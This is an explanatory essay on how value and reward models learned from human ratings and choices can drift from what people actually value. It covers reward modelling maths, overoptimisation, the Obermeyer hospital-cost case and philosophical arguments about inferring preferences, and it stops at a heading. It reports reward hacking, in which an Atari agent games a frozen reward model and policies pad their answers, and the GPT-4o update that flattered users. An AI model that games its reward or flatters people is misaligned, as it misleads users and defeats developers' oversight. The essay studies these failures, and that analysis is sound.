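# How value models learned from observable proxies generalise beyond their training data

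## What is a value model, and what is it learned from?

A value model is any learned function or system that evaluates outcomes or actions by how well they fit human values. Developers use value models to train chatbots and to rank candidate answers, and researchers have also used them to train simulated robots and game-playing programs. A value here is what a person cares about, whether or not they have ever shown it or put it into words. Developers can't record values directly, so they record observable proxies, which are choices, ratings or demonstrations that they treat as evidence of a value. Problems arise when a value model has to evaluate a case unlike any that its proxies came from.

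People build value models because most tasks don't come with a score. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) contrasted Atari games, which keep score, with jobs like answering email or running a business, where the objective can be found only in the user's intentions. They proposed learning the objective from the user's feedback and then training a system to pursue it, which separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. They acknowledged that this assumes a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough.

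In reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by trial and error on a numerical reward, a "value model" or "value function" is instead an estimate of the reward a system can still expect to collect from its current state. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, attribute some of the confusion in the literature to this double meaning. They also treat reward models, the kind of value model most used for chatbots, as targets for optimisation rather than accurate representations of what people value.

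### From behaviour, comparisons and text to a judgement

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action, and searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) outlines the method. An observer records an expert, say a driver choosing routes across a city, and assumes that the driver's policy, the rule for picking actions, is the best possible one for some unknown reward function. An algorithm then looks for a reward function whose best policy would produce the same routes, or nearly the same.

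If that assumption is false, the inferred values can be wrong. For example, a driver who takes the long way round out of habit would be inferred to like long drives. Even if a driver chooses routes flawlessly, many reward functions explain the same routes, so practitioners choose among them using a criterion of their own. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues ran into a related difficulty in a simulation inspired by the Shanghai road network, where correlations among the values made it harder to learn how an agent weighed them.

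Learning from demonstrations also requires a person who can do the task well. Learning from comparisons requires less, since a person can often tell which of two attempts is better without being able to produce either. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a human overseer compared short segments of an agent's behaviour, and an algorithm fitted a reward function to those preferences. The paper describes two ways of checking the result. If a known reward function generated the preferences, researchers can measure how much of that reward the agent collects. Otherwise, they can only judge from the agent's behaviour how well it satisfies the human, and this is the case in which people would need the method. The true reward is the score an outcome would get if the person's values were known exactly, and the experiments that measure error most exactly tend to be those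 in which the researchers supplied it themselves.

For language models the standard tool is the reward model: a value model trained on human comparisons that gives each response a numerical score. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the usual version to a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If response *i* has score $r_i$ and response *j* has score $r_j$, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a judge prefers *i* as

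$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

If two responses score 2 and 1, the model predicts that people will prefer the first 73% of the time, because $e^2$ is about 7.39, $e^1$ is about 2.72, and 7.39 divided by their sum, 10.11, is 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%, because the prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

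To build a reward model, engineers take a language model and add a small layer that outputs one number for a prompt and a response. They train it on pairs of responses in which a person has marked the one they prefer, adjusting the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the person picked the first response and 1.31 if they picked the second, so choices the model rated less probable change the scores more.

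The procedure discards a lot of information. Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence* that adding the same amount to all the scores for a given prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. A score of 2 therefore doesn't mean that a response is good, since it may be the better of two bad ones. Most of the information about how strongly raters prefer a response is also lost, because, as Lambert notes, the most common practice is to reduce graded answers to a winner and a loser. The Bradley–Terry model is a convenient approximation, and Zhao says explicitly that using it does not commit anyone to the view that human values are a single number.

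A language model can also do the judging itself. Engineers give it instructions, a user's question and two answers, and ask which answer is better. One influential prompt, which Lambert reproduces, includes instructions to ignore the length of the answers, their order and the names of the assistants, which suggests that these can bias such judges. *GRAM* (2025) turns the verdict into a score by using the probability that the language model assigns to one response being preferred over a reference response. Such a judge can work without any comparisons collected for the purpose, in which case its evidence about human values is mostly the text it was trained on. Developers can also train it further on comparisons, and then it differs from an ordinary reward model more in how it produces a score than in what it learned from.

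### Training a policy against the score

Developers use a value model to change the behaviour of another system, called the policy. For a chatbot, the policy is the language model that writes the responses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a loop in which developers give the language model a prompt, rate its responses with reward signals, and update it so that higher-rated responses become more likely.

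Left alone, this loop will find whatever scores highest, including responses that score highly by mistake. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, which is zero when the two are identical. Training then maximises

$$\text{average score} \;-\; \beta \times \text{KL}(\text{new policy} \,\|\, \text{starting model})$$

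where $\beta$ sets the price of drift. The best policy under this objective has a simple form. It takes the probability that the starting model gave to each response, multiplies it by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose the starting model can write only the two responses scored 2 and 1, and is equally likely to write either. The best policy writes the higher-scoring response about 52% of the time with $\beta = 10$, 73% with $\beta = 1$, and more than 99.99% with $\beta = 0.1$. The penalty's main use is to hold back responses that the starting model rarely writes. If the starting model writes one response almost always and another one time in a million, the rare response must score about 14 points higher to become equally likely at $\beta = 1$, but only 1.4 points higher at $\beta = 0.1$.

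The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of response that people have already compared, where the scores are assumed to be more trustworthy. It does not correct the scores themselves. Lambert reports that most systems trained on human feedback still used the penalty as of 2026, but in *Lecture 10* of a course on the same subject, he lists recent agent-training recipes that drop it, including those of the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. He ties the penalty's smaller role to rewards that a program can verify, which are much less prone to overoptimisation. Overoptimisation means pursuing a learned score so far that the true reward falls while the score rises. This is a reason to worry less about tasks a program can check, but not about values, which no program can verify.

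Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It inverts the formula above to calculate a score from the policy's own probabilities. Zhao points out that this changes where the proxy sits but doesn't remove the risk of overoptimising it.

### What can change after training

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is later used on. For value models, it is useful to ask what has changed.

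The prompts or situations may change. For example, an assistant whose raters asked about recipes and holidays may start getting questions about tenancy disputes. Statisticians call this covariate shift if the rule connecting inputs to correct answers stays the same. Zhao warns that people often apply the label without checking that the rule has stayed the same.

Optimisation also produces a shift, even if users keep asking the same questions, because the policy begins to write responses that nobody had written when the raters made their comparisons. In bad cases, Lambert says, these include repeated text, sudden switches of language and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a wildly wrong answer. Zhao defines the reward-model generalisation gap as the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on the responses that people compared and how well it does on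 those that the optimised policy writes. Stronger optimisation may move the policy further from the compared responses. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score according to the reward model rose while its score in the game plummeted.

The relation between proxy and value can also change while prompts and responses stay the same. Someone who used to press thumbs-up for a helpful answer may now press it to dismiss the pop-up. People's preferences change too. Lambert and colleagues stress that they drift with experience, and *Lecture 8*, on preference data, adds that they drift even during labelling and depend on how the question is framed. The nearest statistical term is concept shift, a change in the rule that connects inputs to labels. Fresh labels ordinarily reveal concept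 shift, but here the label that matters is the value itself, which nobody collects, so the change can go unnoticed as long as the ratings look normal.

### Three kinds of failure

A company might train a value model to predict whether users will press thumbs-up on an assistant's answers, and then train the assistant to give answers with a high predicted chance of a thumbs-up.

Extrapolation error means that the model wrongly predicts the proxy itself in new cases. The company's raters asked about recipes, where chatty answers did well, so the model predicts a thumbs-up for a chatty answer about an eviction notice, but real tenants press thumbs-down. The company can discover this error by showing such answers to users and counting their ratings, and can fix it by collecting more ratings from the right cases. Doing so improves coverage, which is how well the training data represent the cases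 in which the value model is later used. A better training method applied to the old data can't replace coverage. Zhao proves that if the data contain nothing from some region, two worlds can match on every training example but have opposite correct answers in that region, so no method that uses only those data can guarantee a low error in both. Any bound on the error therefore needs an assumption from outside the data.

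In a link failure, the model predicts the proxy correctly, but the proxy no longer tracks the value. For example, users give a thumbs-up, as the model predicted, to an answer that assures them they will win in court, and then they lose. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar case from paid labelling, where a labeller working under time pressure with ambiguous instructions may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. Testing the model against more ratings of the same kind cannot expose the fault, which is one reason why Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy".

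Something close to this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, whose training included an additional reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI later explained that its offline evaluations had generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The effect of the ratings is hard to isolate, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and believed that together they had weakened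 the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Still, the favourable user test is evidence against a simple misprediction of what users would like, since they apparently did approve of a model that OpenAI later judged to be bad for them.

Underdetermination means that several accounts of a person's values fit all the evidence equally well. Suppose that every answer a user liked was both accurate and reassuring. The user may care about accuracy or about reassurance, and either account fits every rating so far. The two accounts would predict different ratings if the accurate answer were alarming. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) traces part of the problem to the comparison label, which records the winning answer but not the quality that decided the comparison. The model has to infer that quality from patterns across the whole data set, so if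 most winning answers are polite, it can give weight to politeness even on questions where politeness made no difference.

New ratings sometimes settle the matter, for example by showing how the user rates accurate but alarming answers. But a thumbs-down on such an answer might express either a considered wish for comfort or a momentary reaction that the user would disown an hour later, and the rating is the same in both cases. Choosing between these readings requires a normative assumption, which is an assumption about how behaviour relates to values. Behaviour alone cannot supply this assumption. There is a proof about whether unlimited observation could ever replace it, which needs separate discussion.

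A bad answer can be hard to assign to a single kind of error. Zhao describes raters who prefer detailed answers because the terse ones leave out important qualifications. Length and completeness went together in the original comparisons, so the data couldn't show which one the raters valued. The reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality, and the optimised policy pads its answers. If raters reject the padded answers, the reward model has made an extrapolation error, and a new round of comparisons should help. If raters are in a hurry and keep rewarding length, the link between their ratings and quality has failed, and more comparisons will strengthen the reward model's preference for padding.

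## Why can behaviour and feedback come apart from what people value?

People choose and rate things at a particular moment, with particular beliefs, from whatever happens to be on offer. This is what makes link failures possible, and the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers train value models on observable proxies.
2. A proxy indicates a value only under certain conditions, which concern the person's beliefs, options, attention and circumstances.
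3. Those conditions differ between people and change over time.
4. So a model's accuracy about the proxy does not by itself show that it is accurate about the value.

A given model may well be right about people's values, but showing this requires evidence about the conditions as well as the predictions.

### How well the premises hold up

Researchers often seem to treat the proxy and the value as the same thing. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values and that 79% never defined or described what they meant by values. The sample is skewed towards preferences because the team drew it from papers citing four well-known works, three of which have human preferences or human feedback in their titles. Readers scoring the papers agreed about 85%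 of the time on whether a paper based values on preferences or on principles, but only 51% of the time on whether it treated values as static, so the finding that 53% of papers did so deserves little weight.

People choose among options as they understand them, so their choices depend on their beliefs as well as their preferences. The philosopher Daniel Hausman has made this point against economists who infer preferences directly from choices. The driver who takes the long way round may hate long drives and be taking this one only because she thinks the bridge on the short route is closed. When somebody tells her that the bridge is open, she changes her route without any change in what she cares about. Ratings also depend on beliefs, so a tenant's thumbs-up is evidence that a legal answer is correct only if the tenant can tell whether it is.

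The available options also limit what we can learn from people's choices, since a choice gives no evidence about things that were never on offer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an argument by Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum that people also adapt their preferences to what is available to them. Workers who have never had regular hours may stop asking for them, and someone looking only at their requests could then conclude that they don't mind.

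*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes two experiments on how attention and circumstances affect choices. In one, workers picked a free snack for delivery a week later. With the delivery time held fixed, they were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they decided in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, than if they decided after lunch. In the other, students who chose between a coffee mug and cash valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were first given the mug and then offered the chance to sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12. Both groups could leave with the same mug or the same money. A model trained on one group's answers would be off by a factor of about two for the other. It's also unclear what the right answer would be because, as Infante and colleagues point out, the inconsistency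 doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Averaging many ratings cancels the errors caused by variation in these conditions only if the errors point in random directions. Hunger pushes most people towards the same snack, and a confident falsehood can fool most raters, so those errors remain in the average. Averaging also doesn't help if the conditions hold for one group of people and fail for another, since the average then describes the larger group. An AI system in daily use can also alter the conditions itself, by changing what its users believe and notice.

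### Cost as a stand-in for illness

An algorithm that American hospitals used to allocate extra care shows how large the gap between a proxy and what people value can become. Health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to roughly 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, along with their bills, diagnoses and test results.

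The hospital wanted to know which patients would be sickest, but the algorithm predicted which would cost the most in the following year. This seemed reasonable, since sicker patients generally need and receive more care. The algorithm did not use race as an input, and someone checking its cost predictions would have found little wrong with them for either Black or White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. At the median score, the figures were $5,147 and $4,995.

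Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, the threshold for automatic selection into the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at the same score. This happened because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several likely causes, including trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work, distrust of the health system, and doctors' treatment of Black patients. All the patients had insurance, so lack of cover does not explain the difference.

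The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. In practice, human review did little to close the gap. Doctors could consider anyone above the 55th percentile, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores.

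The researchers then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label, the outcome a model learns to predict. They looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model.

| Label the model learned to predict | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
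| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three labels were defensible, and each model predicted the others' outcomes reasonably well, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the top row to the bottom row. This is a link failure that required no change over time. The proxy tracked illness less well for one group from the start, and the model learned the proxy accurately, including that flaw.

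The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it then tried a label that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that "label biases are fixable". This one was fixable because the hospital also kept a record of diagnoses and blood tests, which was closer to what it cared about. That record is still a proxy, since people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses. Developers who train a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings usually have no second record of whether the answers helped people.

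### If preferences are nothing but choices

Some economists would say that preferences are just patterns of choice, rather than something that choices are evidence of. This is revealed preference theory in its strongest form. On this view, to say that Jill prefers tea to coffee is to describe what she picks, or would pick, when she can have either. Paul Samuelson began the programme in 1938 to rid economics of unobservable quantities such as utility. If the strong form is right, a model that predicts all of Jill's choices captures everything there is to know about her preferences.

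Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue against a strict modern form of behaviourism that Gul and Pesendorfer call "mindless economics". Gul and Pesendorfer accept only choices as evidence for economic theories, and they treat two theories that predict the same choices as the same theory. Dietrich and List reply that a theory can be about more than the evidence for it, as when archaeologists dig up pots and pans to develop theories about how people lived. They defend mentalism, the view that preferences and beliefs are real psychological states, as real as electrons, which physicists also cannot observe directly. They add that no science permanently fixes what counts as evidence, so economists may use what people say, and even physiological measurements, alongside what they choose.

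In *In defence of revealed preference theory*, Thoma (2020) defends the behavioural view against the objection from belief. Thoma concedes that economists need some information about a person's mind to describe the options the person is choosing between, but argues that preference itself is still behavioural. In the driver's case, the options would be the long road and a short road that she believes is closed, and her preference would be a pattern in her choices between options described in that way.

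That answers the bridge example, but the behavioural view still has trouble explaining choices. Economists often say that people choose something because they prefer it, but if a preference is just a pattern of choices, it cannot cause those choices. Defenders value the behavioural view partly because it lets economists avoid disputes about how the mind works. Mentalists can avoid them too, by identifying a preference by its role in producing choices and leaving open what in the brain plays that role. Mentalism therefore seems the better account, at least for anyone who wants to explain behaviour as well as describe it.

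Even if the behavioural view is correct, it gives a developer limited help. On Thoma's version, someone has to find out how raters understood the answers they were comparing, which a comparison label does not record. The pattern of choices that makes up a preference also includes choices nobody has yet observed, so the model still has to extrapolate. The view is also only about preferences. If preferences are defined as choices, any gap between people's choices and their values becomes a gap between their preferences and their values. On this definition, a smoker who buys cigarettes every morning and wishes they didn't has a preference for cigarettes, but whether an assistant that helps them buy more is serving their values remains an open question.

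Hausman rejects the behavioural view, but he also leaves a gap between preference and well-being. According to Infante and colleagues, he defines a preference as a person's overall comparative evaluation, which takes in everything the person considers relevant. He denies that well-being consists in satisfying such preferences. He treats them as evidence of well-being, and as good evidence only when they are self-interested, well informed and undistorted. People care about more than their own well-being, but the same reasoning applies to whatever they value, because a preference based on a false belief can lead them away from it.

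### Correcting the choices

If hunger and framing distort choices, an analyst could try to correct for the distortion, which Hausman calls preference purification. The analyst treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructs the preferences the person would have acted on without those mistakes. In the version that Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler made popular, the standard is what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

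Economists have several ways of inferring what people value from biased choices. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel suggest discarding the choices people made while their judgement was impaired and relying on the rest. Others estimate the bias and remove it. Suppose a physician must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers about medical risks contradict one another. The physician fits a model to the answers, with one term for how the patient distorts probabilities and another for how much more heavily the patient weighs losses than gains. The physician then resets both terms to the values for an unbiased person and uses the corrected model to choose the treatment. Some AI researchers have similarly proposed systems that learn people's biases along with their preferences, although separating the two raises formal problems of its own.

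Infante and colleagues object that purification assumes each person has an inner rational agent, a perfect reasoner with consistent preferences, whose choices are distorted by faulty psychology. Their example is Joe, a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but no limits on his attention, knowledge, intelligence or self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not settle which is better overall. If they don't, and he feels drawn to whichever is at the front, he makes no error of reasoning by taking it. His choices would then depend on the display, as Joe's do, and there would be no hidden preference for an analyst to recover. If rationality required him to rank every option, he would have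 to make up a ranking, and there is no reason to think Joe already had it.

The objection does not rule out every correction. Energy companies sell identical gas and electricity at different prices, and customers facing complicated tariffs often fail to find the cheapest. Infante and colleagues accept that this may reasonably be called a mistake, because the ranking of bills by size does not depend on anyone's perceptions. The driver who is wrong about the bridge seems similar. Purification is therefore most convincing when a person is wrong about a fact that someone else can check, and least convincing when a person's reasons leave a choice open and their attention settles it. In a choice like Joe's, a value model with a built-in correction for bias would still produce an answer, but it would come from the designers' assumptions.

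Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer a gentler correction, which explains much apparent irrationality as a sensible use of limited time and thought, and gives more weight to choices made after longer deliberation. This still ties preferences to what people would do if they were more thoughtful and better informed, so it has some of the same difficulty. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also allow that people may have no preference between some options, so they don't need SuperReasoner to rank the cake and the fruit.

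### Why preferences may be the wrong target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mainly object that even an undistorted preference is only an ordering of two options, which people construct from their reasons and values. They describe three stages: people evaluate the options by several standards, such as honesty, beauty or health, weigh the results against each other where they can, and then decide. A comparison label records only the decision. They argue that without information about why someone preferred one option, a model is unlikely to predict that person's preferences about new options in ways the person would endorse.

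Standards such as honesty and helpfulness are hard to reduce to surface features. Philosophers call them thick concepts because they both describe and evaluate. Judging whether an action was helpful requires working out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to it. The same action can help one person and hinder another, so the features of past helpful actions are a poor guide to the next case.

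Weighing the standards can also fail to produce a ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must either stay in a democracy and face a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option and yet not regard them as equal. A single numerical score can't represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

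People's preferences also change over time. If people revise a preference because they have learned something, a system could aim at what they would want once informed. But when people take up a religion, come to love an art form by practising it, or get used to bad conditions, the later preference is not necessarily better informed than the earlier one, or the earlier than the later. A system that aims to satisfy whatever a person wants at the time could do so by changing what they want.

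Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should follow standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards. They present the paper as a critical review and a research agenda, not a decisive argument for any one thesis. Negotiation would add evidence that preference data leave out, because people who negotiate a standard have to give reasons. But the original argument still applies, because an agreed standard is also a record that particular people made with particular cases in mind. A model that has learned to apply the standard to familiar requests may misapply it to unfamiliar ones.

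### Chang's case against proxies

The philosopher Ruth Chang goes further and rejects the assumption that a designer can always achieve an evaluative goal, such as hiring the best candidate, by pursuing a non-evaluative proxy across a wide range of circumstances. She called this the "values proxy" assumption in a talk at Oxford in February 2025, which Cheng summarises in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*. For example, a hiring algorithm that looks for CVs resembling those of current staff could mark down good applicants because they differ demographically from the people already hired. Chang holds that such proxies must fail across a wide range of circumstances, and that current AI design therefore guarantees misalignment in the long run.

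The argument from changing conditions cannot support "must", since it shows only that a proxy may fail. Chang attributes the necessity to the nature of value, but Cheng's summary does not include the steps of her argument. The hospital case partly supports her conclusion. Cost, a non-evaluative proxy, failed badly. The count of chronic conditions was also non-evaluative but did much better, which suggests that the choice of proxy matters a great deal even if none is perfect. Chang proposes small, specialised systems that mostly process evaluative facts directly. Those facts would presumably have to reach the machine through people's recorded judgements, so designers would still need to know when a record can be trusted.

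Chang's other argument concerns what she calls hard choices. Most quantitative work assumes that one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another. Chang believes that two options can also be "on a par", meaning that each is better in some respects and they are comparable overall, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Careers in law and philosophy might be on a par for a particular person. Suppose a reward model gives both careers a score of 5 and so predicts an even split. If a small pay rise lifts law to 5.1, the model ranks law first and predicts that people will choose it about 52% of the time. Someone for whom the careers are on a par may still find neither better after the rise, whereas if they had been exactly equal, any improvement would have made law better. Designers could represent such cases with a range of scores or with several scores, both of which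 Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list as alternatives.

Chang thinks that people resolve hard choices by committing to an option, and that the commitment makes the option more valuable for them, so better notation would not satisfy her. Other people drift into an option without committing to it, and an outside observer might record the same choice in both cases. If Chang is right, some values do not exist until the person commits, and a machine that correctly predicted the commitment would still not have made it on the person's behalf.

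The damage this does depends on how common hard choices are. In *Ruth Chang*, an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, the interviewer suggested that AI would go wrong only in hard cases. Chang replied by comparing AI to well-meaning parents who pick their child's career, spouse and city. None of the picks need be bad, but the child ends up living the life the parents chose. The reply is fair, but it shifts the complaint from bad outcomes to lost agency, because a machine that picks between two options that really are on a par has not picked the worse one.

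Her practical proposal is to have systems recognise hard choices and hand them back to people. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project to build this into simplified "toy" models. In recruitment, for instance, the system would stop when two candidates were on a par and ask the hiring committee which values mattered most. A toy model will not settle whether a large language model could reliably tell a hard choice from one about which it lacks information.

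### Good enough within a limited range

Chang's claim is about wide ranges of circumstances, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say explicitly that narrow ones are different. When people shop for groceries, plan a trip or check maths homework, they usually know how to trade quality against price, or correctness against length, so one score can represent their preferences well enough. On this view, a reward model that learned how well responses follow instructions is a reasonable guide to instruction-following, but is unlikely to be a good guide to what would benefit the user overall. Much of the everyday usefulness of chatbots is consistent with this view, and a proxy that works in one setting is worth keeping even if it would fail in another.

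But a proxy can fail even when the task is narrow. The hospital algorithm did a single job, for insured patients, at the kind of institution it was built to serve, and its proxy still failed for one group of those patients. Cost would have been a fair measure of illness among people with equal access to care, but access was unequal and the cost data did not show this. Similarly, ratings of an assistant's answers about tenancy law are a fair measure of their quality only if the raters can tell good advice from bad. A developer could check this by having housing lawyers review a sample of the answers, or by following up with tenants after their hearings.

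## Could unlimited observation of behaviour settle what a person values?

A developer who distrusts one record of behaviour can look for another, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they turned from bills to diagnoses. But even a great many records may not rule out every wrong account of a person's values. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah describes a test of whether they could, under the most favourable conditions. An observer with unlimited computing power can put a person into any simulated situation, with false memories of how they got there, and watch what they do.

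Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, assumed that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing. They proved that the observer still can't work out what the person values without assuming something about how people turn values into actions.

### One behaviour, many explanations

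Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person in two parts: a reward function, $R$, and a planner, $p$, which turns the reward function into a policy, $\pi$. The planner contains all of the person's skill, forgetfulness and bias. Observers see only the policy, so they have to accept any pair for which

$$p(R) = \pi$$

Knowing a person's full policy $\pi$ rules out no reward function. Any reward function $R$, however absurd, can be paired with a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives, and that pair fits everything the person does or would do.

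Anyone who knows the policy can construct three extreme pairs without learning anything else about the person:

- A perfect planner, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. On this account people want exactly what they do and never make a mistake.
- A reversing planner, which always picks the action with the lowest reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. On this account everything people do is a mistake.
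- An indifferent planner, which produces the same policy whatever the rewards are, with a reward of 0 for everything. On this account people want nothing.

A less extreme case shows why the choice between such accounts matters. A man who smokes every day may want to smoke, may do it out of habit, or may want to stop and keep failing. In each case, we can set the reward for a day without cigarettes to 0.

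| Reading | Reward for a day of smoking | How he gets from reward to action | Prediction | Help that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He wants to smoke | 1 | He picks what he values most | He smokes | Keep him supplied |
| He smokes from habit | 0 | He repeats what he did yesterday | He smokes | Decide by what else he values, such as money or health |
| He wants to stop and fails | −1 | Craving overrides his aim | He smokes | Keep cigarettes out of the house |

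The readings are interchangeable for predicting what he does, but they imply different choices once an AI assistant takes over his shopping and can change what is in the house.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the possible harm as regret, which here means a loss rather than a feeling. Regret is the reward the best policy would have earned minus the reward the chosen policy earns, both measured by the person's true reward function:

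$$\text{regret}(\pi, R) = V^{*}_{R} - V^{\pi}_{R}$$

If the man wants to stop and the assistant keeps him supplied, he gets −1 a day when he could have had 0, so the regret is 1 a day. If he wants to smoke and the assistant throws his cigarettes away, he gets 0 when he could have had 1, and the regret is again 1. An assistant that chose between the two by tossing a coin every morning would have an expected daily regret of one half on either reading, and no strategy can guarantee less. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a system does, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function compatible with the observed behaviour. This is a worst case, but observation alone can't rule it out.

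The policy already includes whether the man would accept a place at a stop-smoking clinic. His answer would be good evidence in ordinary life, but every reading can explain it. If he wants to smoke and still goes to the clinic, he may be humouring his doctor. If he wants to stop and doesn't go, that is one more failure to act on what he wants. Some of these explanations are strained, but rejecting them for that reason means judging them by something other than their fit to behaviour.

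### Why a preference for simple explanations doesn't help

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this preference, Occam's razor, could pick out the true pair. They measured a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

The simplest pair that fits the person's behaviour might need a program a million bits long. Applying its planner to its reward function gives the person's policy. One short routine can turn that policy into a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and another can add a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. If the two routines take 200 bits in total, the program for this perfect planner and its reward function is at most 1,000,200 bits long.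 The same holds for the other two extreme pairs, so the programs for all three are always close to the shortest possible. The argument needs a programming language that can express these routines briefly, as ordinary ones can.

They also proved that the exact opposite of any account is about as simple as the account itself. Adding one minus sign in front of the reward function and another inside the planner makes the program barely longer and leaves the behaviour the same, because the two signs cancel. But in the new account, the person wants to avoid everything they wanted in the original.

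Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, in what they label a conjecture, that the true pair is probably much more complex than the extreme ones. It would have to specify how biased people are, and about what. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. The true pair would have to include figures like these for every bias, and also settle which oddities are biases and which are tastes. People disagree about this across cultures, and one person's answer sometimes changes with the wording of the question.

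The conjecture is open to doubt. Human behaviour is complicated too, and the conjecture holds only if the true pair is more complicated than the shortest program for that behaviour. If the brain contains something like a set of aims and a planner, the shortest program might contain them as well. The extreme pairs would then be slightly longer than the true one, and Occam's razor would favour the truth. Under the usual version of the rule, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so even a ten-bit advantage would make the truth about a thousand times more probable than a given rival. But a margin this small can depend on the observer's choice of programming language, and another language might favour the rival by ten bits, so it would be a poor basis for deciding what a person values.

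Other measures of simplicity have much the same problem. Penalising programs that run slowly leaves the indifferent pair close to the shortest, and limiting the complexity of the planner or the reward function separately doesn't help, because each extreme pair has at least one very simple part. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that banning the three extreme pairs by name would still leave hybrids, such as a planner that ignores rewards in some situations and maximises them in others. Many hard cases in real life look like this. The smoker, for example, may be making a mistake by smoking without being mistaken in everything else they do.

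### Perfect rationality isn't enough either

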